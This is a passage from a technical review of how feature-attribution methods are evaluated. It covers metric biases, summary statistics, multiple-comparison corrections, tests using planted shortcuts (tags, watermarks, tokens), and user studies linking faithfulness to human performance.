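### Does occlusion win because it resembles the tests?

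Occlusion's resemblance to the metrics probably explains part of its lead on documents. Saifullah and colleagues gave the metrics the same feature groups and reference values as the methods. Occlusion and feature ablation had their clearest leads on two metrics that remove a single feature or a small group at a time. One of these is the faithfulness estimate, which feature ablation matches by design.

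Feature ablation most closely matches the tests, but it did not rank first overall. Occlusion ranked above it on faithfulness, perhaps because occlusion's window covers eight tokens at once and can detect evidence repeated across neighbouring words. Raw attention came second even though it never alters the input, ahead of LIME and KernelSHAP, which do.

LIME and KernelSHAP were also given less computation than occlusion, with only 200 altered copies of the input each. For a document of 512 tokens with an image 224 pixels square, occlusion on LayoutLMv3 needs 1,110 altered copies, one per window: 127 each for the text, the word positions and the layout, plus 729 for the image. Such a document can have over 1,000 features, and 200 copies are far too few to estimate that many Shapley values reliably.

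Occlusion's lead doesn't extend to photographs, where Petsiuk and colleagues found it the worst of four methods on both deletion and insertion. A stricter test on documents would use reference values that none of the methods had used and would remove different units, such as whole lines. For now, the results support only the claim that occlusion is good at predicting what happens when someone blanks out parts of a document.

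### Three summaries, three winners

How an evaluator summarises the scores can also determine the order. Suppose three methods, F, G and H, explain six inputs, and a higher score is better.

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of inputs 1 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Score on each of inputs 4 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score on input 6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean score | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
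| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Share of inputs won | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |

F has the best mean score because of one input. H ranks first on the most inputs but last on all the others. G has the best mean rank and never comes last, which matters most if a bad explanation can do real harm.

Mean ranks also depend on which methods are compared. If F is removed, G and H each win three inputs and tie with a mean rank of 1.5, so G's lead over H depended entirely on F. Naretto and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which compares mean ranks, so adding a third method can change its result for the other two. Saifullah and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each pair with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between two methods by size, then compares the sum of the ranks favouring one method with the sum favouring the other.

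When choosing between a fast method and a slow one, Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting the share of inputs on which each scores better. They compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which takes much longer because it averages DeepLIFT over many reference images. The two methods had similar scores overall. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics, which might justify the extra time. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images.

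### Fair conditions for every method

Several of these rankings could change if the evaluator treated the methods more equally. The evaluator should give each method the same number of model runs, or plot each method's score against the number of runs. The evaluator should also tune each method with the same effort, on inputs kept out of the final test. Caicedo and colleagues disclose that they calibrated NObSP-CAM, their own heat-map method for image networks, on the same image set they drew the test images from. This could have helped NObSP-CAM, although it still finished slightly behind Grad-CAM.

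The methods also need to score features of the same size. Saifullah and colleagues added up each method's scores within each word or patch before testing the method. Li and colleagues left LIME out of their image results because it scores whole segments of a picture.

Scores are easier to interpret when compared with that of a control explanation. In the ResNet-50 results, a random order gets an AOPC of 0.599, Grad-CAM gets 0.628 and integrated gradients gets 0.709, so Grad-CAM's advantage over random is only about a quarter of that of integrated gradients. The edge filter and central spot that Stassin and colleagues used as controls are harder to beat than random scores.

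Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing the metrics in a pilot study. In their example, they ran every metric on 64 images, dropped those that ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, and kept only one from each group of highly correlated metrics. Consistency doesn't make a metric valid, so the evaluator still needs a reason to think each remaining metric suits the question. The evaluator should also leave the pilot images out of the final comparison, because the chosen metrics could happen to favour one method on those images.

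### Paired differences and many comparisons

Some predictions are much easier to change than others, whatever the explanation. If every method explains the same inputs, the evaluator can subtract one method's score from another's on each input, which removes much of that variation.

Caicedo and colleagues compared NObSP-CAM with Grad-CAM on 24 combinations of dataset and network, using about 200 images for each. They hid patches in order of importance and measured the drop in the class probability. NObSP-CAM scored 0.011 lower on average, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to −0.009. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, resampling the paired differences 10,000 times and recalculating the average each time. The interval shows that the difference is statistically clear but small, while a p-value would not show its size.

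Testing many pairs of methods produces false positives. If no real differences existed, 24 independent comparisons would still yield at least one p-value below 0.05 about 71% of the time. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, NObSP-CAM led by 0.013 with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.026, which just excludes zero, but the p-value was 1 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Caicedo and colleagues used the Holm correction. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

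### Why one model is not enough

The narrow interval from −0.012 to −0.009 is calculated as if each image were separate evidence. But the results for all images explained on one network reflect that network's peculiarities, so a thousand images from one network are evidence about that network only.

Across the 12 combinations in Caicedo and colleagues' main results, the average difference ranges from −0.038 to 0.013. Counting each combination as one observation gives a mean of −0.014 and an interval from about −0.023 to −0.005. Grad-CAM still leads. The interval is six times as wide, although it also uses only half as many combinations. Explaining more images would do little to narrow it. The evaluator would need more models, including several copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights.

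Saifullah and colleagues did treat each combination of dataset and model as one observation, but this left them with few observations for some tasks. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, so under the Holm correction the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/78, or 0.00064. With n combinations, the lowest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is

2/2ⁿ

and it does so only when the same method wins every time. At least 12 combinations are therefore necessary before any pair can pass. The classification task had exactly 12, so the first pair to pass had to have the same winner in all of them. Question answering had only four, where the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, and Saifullah and colleagues ran no pairwise tests for it. When they describe methods as statistically indistinguishable, the cause may be a shortage of models and not equal quality. They also report only one trained model per combination,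 so nobody knows how much the ranks would change after retraining.

### What toolkits leave to the user

Software can handle much of the routine work. Captum computes attributions, and Quantus, from Hedström and colleagues, provides metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. OpenXAI adds datasets, trained models and public leaderboards for tabular data. torchxai, from Saifullah and colleagues, can explain many outputs of one document together, which made occlusion up to 189 times faster on forms with an average of 179 words to label. Explaining outputs together doesn't speed up tests that remove features in order of importance, because each output has its own order.

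A user of Quantus still has to choose the model score, the size of a feature, the reference value, the models and the statistics. Caicedo and colleagues used Quantus to calculate a faithfulness correlation for single pixels, and all the heat-map methods scored near zero. They judged single pixels too small a unit for such coarse maps and wrote their own test, which hides patches instead. A user who stopped at the pixel-level result might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

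A software setting can change which method the user is testing, as *OpenXAI*'s perfect score for integrated gradients suggests. Lee and colleagues also found an error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore report the software versions and settings, as well as the score for every input so that others can recalculate the ranking with a different summary statistic.

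## Can explanations reveal what a model has wrongly learned?

A model can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. It may stop working when the hospital buys a new scanner. Developers often compute attributions to look for shortcuts, so a natural test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it reveals them.

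Suppose a reviewer sees a model's explanations and must either flag the model as faulty or pass it as sound. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that the reviewer passes. A reviewer who ignores the explanations and flags models at random with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. The explanations therefore help only if they raise the sum above 1.

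### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some popular methods can fail to raise the sum at all. The argument needs four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness, so its attributions add up to the change in score from the reference.
- The method is linear, so the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.
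- The question is about how the model behaves near the input, and the reference lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Fixing a model's behaviour near the input must leave it free to vary elsewhere, as it is in neural networks.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. An example with a single feature shows the problem. Three lenders score applicants by salary, in thousands, and each lender's scores follow straight lines between the points in the table. The applicant earns 50, and the reference salary is 20.

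| Lender | Score at 20 | Score at 45 | Score at 50 | Score at 55 | Attribution | Slope at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

With only one feature, the attribution must equal s(50) − s(20) by completeness, which is 0.5 for all three lenders. Yet a small raise would help the applicant at P, make no difference at Q and hurt the applicant at R. Someone who sees the attribution and answers "a raise would help" with probability q is right about P with probability q and about R with probability 1 − q, and these add up to 1, as they do for random guessing. Adding terms for other features to each lender's score doesn't change this, because linearity keeps the salary's attribution at 0.5.

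The same argument applies to whether the model uses a feature near this input. Q gives salary an attribution of 0.5 even though small changes in salary have no effect on the score. If the score fell and then climbed back to its starting value at 50, salary would get an attribution of zero even though small changes in it would affect the score.

The gradient, a much simpler method, separates the three lenders perfectly. Its advantage holds only for very small changes, because a slope guarantees nothing about the next input unless the reader knows how fast the slope can change, as Günther and colleagues showed.

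The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary trained networks. Extra knowledge about the model can also make the attribution useful. For example, anyone who knows that a lender's score is a straight line can divide 0.5 by 30 to get the right slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task concretely and then test it directly by running the model. To find out whether a salary of 55 would help, the applicant's adviser can enter 55. If the question covers many possible changes, and a random one has probability p of revealing the behaviour, then n random tries will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, 44 tries bring this probability below 1%.

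Testing a model by changing its inputs works only if the user knows what to change. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag can paste the tag into other images, but nobody can design such a test for a fault they haven't thought of. An attribution scores every feature, whether or not the user suspects it, so it could be most valuable for finding unknown faults.

### Planted backgrounds, labels and tags

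Researchers deliberately plant faults to test whether attributions expose them in practice. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and tried about 15 attribution methods on them.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most maps gave weight to the background |
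| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a correctly labelled training set |
| Lost weights | Reset layers to random values, as in a randomisation test | Guided backpropagation and related methods again hardly changed |
| Wrong kind of input | Gave clothing images to networks trained on digits, animals or photographs | Maps often looked normal, although the rankings of pixels were mostly unrelated |

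The network did learn the shortcut, since it was right 97% of the time on backgrounds with no animal in them. The evidence that every method detected the shortcut is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues used the similarity index SSIM to compare each map with two masks. The first marked the whole background as relevant. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The second weighted the background by the method's own attribution for a scene without an animal. All the methods scored at least 0.78 against the second mask, and VarGrad scored 0.98, but these scores partly reflect each method's consistency with itself.

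They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one with a shortcut. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected the models with the other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They might have found the attributions more useful in a task they knew less about.

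In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues looked more closely at shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. They added one of three signals to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tested directly whether a network had learned the shortcut, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the signal. A network counted as faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

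The table shows SSIM for networks that estimate a child's bone age from X-rays of the hand, with the tag as the planted signal.

| Method | Faulty network's map and the tag | Sound network's map and the tag | Faulty and sound networks' maps, no tag in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

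All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a large extent when the network did not. For dog breeds, the gradient's map matched the tag better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The last column covers the case of a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this developer could not detect the fault from the maps. The low figures for three of the methods don't fully support that conclusion, because they mean that the faulty and sound networks produced different maps. But the maps of two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, and an untagged image has no tag for a map to highlight.

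A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, had similar results. Without explanations, participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave both sound and faulty models a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's rating to 3, which was not low enough to count as a rejection. Warning participants about possible shortcuts left that rating at 3. Only warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV, which is not an attribution method, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, so the user has to suspect the tag already.

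### Planted words

Text allows a cleaner test, because a shortcut can be a word that occurs nowhere else. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens that determined the label to part of a training set. In the simplest version, one token decided the label. In another, that token counted only if a second token was present. In the hardest, the order of two tokens decided the label. Models trained on the altered data clearly learned the rule, since they were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts containing the shortcut, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data.

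For short film reviews, the table shows each method's precision, the share of the planted tokens that the method ranked at the top. The LSTM is an older kind of network than BERT and reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
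| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient is nearly perfect at finding shortcut tokens for BERT, but for the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input does far better on the LSTM than on BERT. A developer who chose a method because it found single-token shortcuts in an LSTM could therefore miss the same shortcut in BERT.

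Implementation details matter as much as the choice of method. A token's gradient is a vector with one number for each dimension of the token's embedding. The results above use the length of that vector (its L2 norm). Averaging the numbers instead, as some earlier papers recommended, cuts precision for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4 on single tokens, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues trained one model for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

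These tests include only models that have the shortcut, so they measure whether a method detects it, but not whether the method raises false alarms about models without it.

### Watermarks with and without a meaning

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP heat maps for an image classifier's horse predictions highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared mostly on pictures of horses. This became a standard example of an explanation exposing a shortcut. But the heat maps might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had never learned to link it with horses.

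Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility in *Feature salience*, published in February 2026. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- **Class-dependent:** a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it appears on half of each, so it gives no information about the class.
- **Absent:** no image has a watermark.

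They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. The networks trained on class-dependent watermarks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when the watermarks were balanced. The networks trained on balanced watermarks scored about 0.89 in every condition.

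The researchers then explained each test image with and without a watermark, using five methods at their default settings. They ignored the signs of the attributions and calculated

relative importance = (average importance of a watermark pixel) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole image)

The results are for cat images with a watermark. A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels receive twice the average importance. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two variants of LRP.

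| Method | Trained on class-dependent watermarks | Trained on balanced watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge filter, which never uses the network, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.79, well within the range of the explanation methods. Many of the heat maps also looked like the filter's output.

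Clark and colleagues summarised the results with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that one factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from class-dependent or balanced watermarks accounted for only 2% or 3%. All five methods gave slightly more importance to the class-dependent watermark on average, but the two distributions overlapped so much that one could hardly tell from a single heat map which kind the network had learned from.

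A reviewer who flagged every network whose map highlighted the watermark would flag all three kinds of network. Their sensitivity would be 1 and their specificity 0, which is no better than guessing.

### Is the highlighted watermark an error?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mainly reflect eye-catching structures in the image and depend little on the model. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a network can respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class, and a faithful attribution should then assign importance to the watermark.

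The networks' performance suggests that some of them responded to the watermark. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when the watermarks were balanced and 0.85 when most of them were on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark must have changed some of these networks' scores, and their maps also gave it the most importance. Networks trained on balanced watermarks may use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract its brightness from the fur underneath. The training data also matter more when all three kinds of network are compared, accounting for 8% to 31% of the variation, which could not happen if the maps did not depend on the model.

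A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white instead of black. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that these methods follow raw pixel values. For GradientSHAP, part of the reason is that it compares each picture with a reference value of zero. Reversing the colours changes that reference from black to white, and a pale watermark differs much less from white. The explanation of the same picture would therefore change with the encoding, even for a user who never chose the reference.

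Ignoring the signs may also have hidden useful information. Suppose the watermark has two pixels. Their attributions might be 2 and 2 in a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", but 2 and −2 in a network that merely reacts to it. The average size is 2 in both cases, but the signed totals are 4 and 0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows how signs can help, using a network trained on faces in which a bolder watermark usually meant a smile. For one face without a smile, LRP counted the mouth in favour of "not smiling" and the bold watermark against it, as we would expect from a network that had learned the shortcut.

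Clark and colleagues used one network design and one watermark, so other models might give clearer results. But even if every map in their study was faithful, it was the fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 that revealed the shortcut, and measuring that fall required no explanation method. A heat map could still prompt a developer to test the watermark, and a false alarm would then lead to only one extra test. Heat maps don't help in this way with faults that don't stand out in the image, such as the blurred background.

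### Comparing several models

Newer tests vary the shortcut and check whether the explanation changes with it, because a single heat map can't show how much of its pattern is due to the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) introduces a method that traces a prediction back to parts of the training images. It tests the method on networks trained on images of dogs, ships and cars, varying how often a small patch appeared in the training data. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside it.

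*Hide and Seek* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations made of concepts instead of pixels. As a network relies more on a planted shortcut, the importance of the real concepts should fall. For one existing method, tested on photographs of faces, it instead rose sharply when the shortcut always matched the correct label, even though the network could no longer classify clean images well. The correlation with the expected pattern was −0.84.

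In practice, a developer usually can't set the strength of an unknown shortcut, but may be able to train more than one model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. A permutation test then shuffles the data to check whether the differences are larger than chance would be likely to produce. This provides the comparison that the original watermark example lacked, but it requires access to suitable models, which an outside auditor may not have.

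### When the fault is discrimination

Shortcuts can also involve race or sex, and the people who must notice them are often not experts. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested how non-experts read the displays that five tools, including LIME and SHAP, produce for biased models. Displays that people understood better made them see more bias and trust the model less, which is the right reaction to a biased model. But changing a display's design to make the bias less apparent could restore trust even when people still understood the display well, so a reviewer's judgment can depend on the display as well as the model.

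Additions to an explanation can have a similar effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a discriminatory model, and some saw statistics on its accuracy alongside the explanation. Such additions led to unjustified support for the model. A model can be accurate overall and still discriminate, so the statistics gave participants no reason to think it was fair.

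Developers can also build models that mislead explanation methods, though none of the models in these experiments was designed to do so. Sarpong and Commey include this risk in their list of common failures.

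## Do more faithful explanations help people more?

Researchers often treat a better faithfulness score as a sign that an explanation will be more useful to its reader. The most direct experiment on this question, from 2026, found that large errors in an explanation can leave people barely able to predict a classifier's decisions, but that fewer than half of the people who saw fully correct explanations could predict them well.

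### What researchers measure in people

In forward simulation, people try to predict a model's outputs and are scored on the share they get right. The explanation must not give away the model's output, as LIME's display does by including the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore let people study explanations of some inputs and then tested them on others. They also made sure the model was wrong on half of the test inputs. Otherwise, someone who knew nothing about the model could predict its outputs well by giving the correct answer to each case.

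Hase and Bansal also changed counterfactual simulation, in which people had looked for an edit that would change the model's output. In their version, people see an explained prediction and an edited version of its input, and predict the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version to test attributions put into words and the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

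Other studies measure how accurate people are when they make decisions with a model's help. If every decision has two options, then

joint accuracy = q·f + (1 − q)·r

where q is the share of cases the model gets right, f is the share of its correct outputs that people accept, and r is the share of its wrong outputs that they reject. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and people without explanations accept 70% of its correct outputs and reject 50% of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 0.66. If an explanation persuades them to accept 90% of all outputs, right or wrong, f rises to 0.9, r falls to 0.1, and joint accuracy rises to 0.74. The explanation has improved their decisions while making them much worse at catching errors.

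Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a study of reliance has to report how often people do each. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely on a model more whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, describes an experiment in which seeing a model's confidence score helped people agree with the model more when it was more confident, but saliency maps did not. In a study of medical diagnosis, maps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but maps shown with the model's predictions and scores did. That result can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the predictions.

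Ratings are the cheapest measure. Participants say on a scale how far they trust the model, or how satisfied they are with the explanation.

### Why ratings can differ from performance

Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions from 32 students. They used film reviews and the Adult income data, and compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchors, which give a rule instead of scores.
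- Prototypes, which are similar known cases.
- Decision boundary explanations, which list edits that would flip the output.
- A composite of the other four.

Participants predicted the model's outputs, saw explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. They also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, text (points) | Change in accuracy, tables (points) | Rating, text | Rating, tables |
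|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The composite had the second-highest rating on tabular data but hardly changed accuracy there. For individual text predictions, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Ratings therefore predicted performance poorly, although a modest link remains possible.

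The study was also too small to rank the explanations. Most of the changes in the table have a margin of error of 9 points or more. Only LIME's gain on tabular data had a p-value below 0.05, and at 0.014 it would not pass a Holm correction for the table's ten comparisons. Hase and Bansal collected ratings but didn't compute faithfulness metrics, so their study doesn't test whether more faithful explanations are more useful.

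Ratings can differ from performance because people usually can't check an explanation against the model, so they rate its plausibility. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, 50 people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident in about the same proportion of their wrong answers as their right ones.

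Researchers still use ratings as evidence. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed the training of image networks to make their saliency maps sparser and steadier, and 65 people rated the new maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings show that the maps look better, but not that people learned more from them.

### Do the metrics predict which methods help?

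Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of the early comparisons, with 1,150 people and three image classification tasks. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong. About 30 people saw each kind of explanation for each task. They studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on new images without them. Their score was

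Utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

averaged over three sessions. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The control was a map of eye-catching regions that ignored the classifier.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
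| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Every method beat the control on the first two tasks, so people learned something about the classifier from real attributions. None helped on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM went from first place to last. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average in the table (1.11 against 1.09).

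They also report that no faithfulness metric predicted whether a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a map looked were better at predicting when explanations would fail. But with so few methods, failing to find a link is only weak evidence that none exists. If each of six methods contributes one metric score and one Utility score, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

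*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) studied decisions about images that people and a model made together. As Baer and colleagues summarise it, the automatic metrics had no relationship with how well the pair did. Participants often succeeded even when the heat map missed the object, which suggests they could recognise the object themselves.

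In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, performance and metrics in a single study. They randomly assigned 166 people, all graduates in information or communication technology, to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their saliency maps. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would get right.

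| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Share of images predicted wrongly | Lower | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Share of relevance inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

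Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM's users made the best estimates of accuracy, but their advantage over guided backpropagation's users was only 2.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.2), and their error rate was not far from the 0.5 that guessing would give. Guided backpropagation led on four of the study's seven metrics, although it is one of the methods whose explanations hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

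Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when the maps for that class had better metric scores. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME. Less stable maps were associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME.

These links are less certain than their p-values suggest. The metric scores varied only between the 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants, but not for other differences between classes. If a class happened to have both unstable maps and an accuracy that was easy to guess, every participant's answer about that class would count as further evidence for a link between the two.

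### The confound in comparisons of real methods

Baer and colleagues point out that in all comparisons of real methods, the methods differ in how their explanations look as well as in how faithful they are. Grad-CAM produces a few smooth regions, guided backpropagation produces fine outlines, and LIME cuts the image into segments. If people do better with Grad-CAM, the reason could be its faithfulness, its simplicity or its appearance. A simple map could also help people enough to hide the harm from being less faithful.

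Kares and colleagues also displayed each method's maps differently. They laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, and showed the guided backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. These are the usual ways to present each method, and every participant also saw the original photograph above the map. But Kares and colleagues accept that the visible background could partly explain why Grad-CAM's users did best.

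The methods in such studies may also have differed too little in faithfulness for any effect on people to be detectable. The tasks used images, so participants could rely on what they saw for themselves when the explanation was poor.

Experiments that include deliberately wrong explanations avoid part of this problem. Baer and colleagues describe three, with tasks involving birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Wrong explanations harmed people's performance in these experiments. However, the experiments compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones, and they measured the decisions people made with the model's help. An obvious error might make those decisions worse by destroying trust, without affecting how well people understand the model.

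### An experiment that sets the correctness directly

Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of the explanation while keeping its appearance the same. They also replaced images with abstract curves so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

Each curve had 200 points and moved up and down at random. The researchers added either a peak or a valley, 30 points long, somewhere in each curve. A simulated classifier labelled a curve A if it had the added peak and B if it had the added valley. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation to find the added one. The explanation was a heat map that highlighted a stretch of 30 points but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley.

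Correctness was the share of the true stretch that the highlight covered. At 100% the highlight matched the stretch, and at 70% it was shifted sideways so that it covered 21 of the 30 points. The researchers added the same amount of noise to the heat maps at every correctness level to make them look like real attributions.

They randomly assigned 200 people to correctness levels of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone completed 20 training trials, predicting the label and then seeing the classifier's answer. In the 20 test trials that followed, participants still saw the heat map but not the answer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

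| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The next table compares pairs of levels. Cohen's d is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the pooled standard deviation.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Cohen's d |
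|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | −0.31 |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | −0.76 |
| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | −0.87 |
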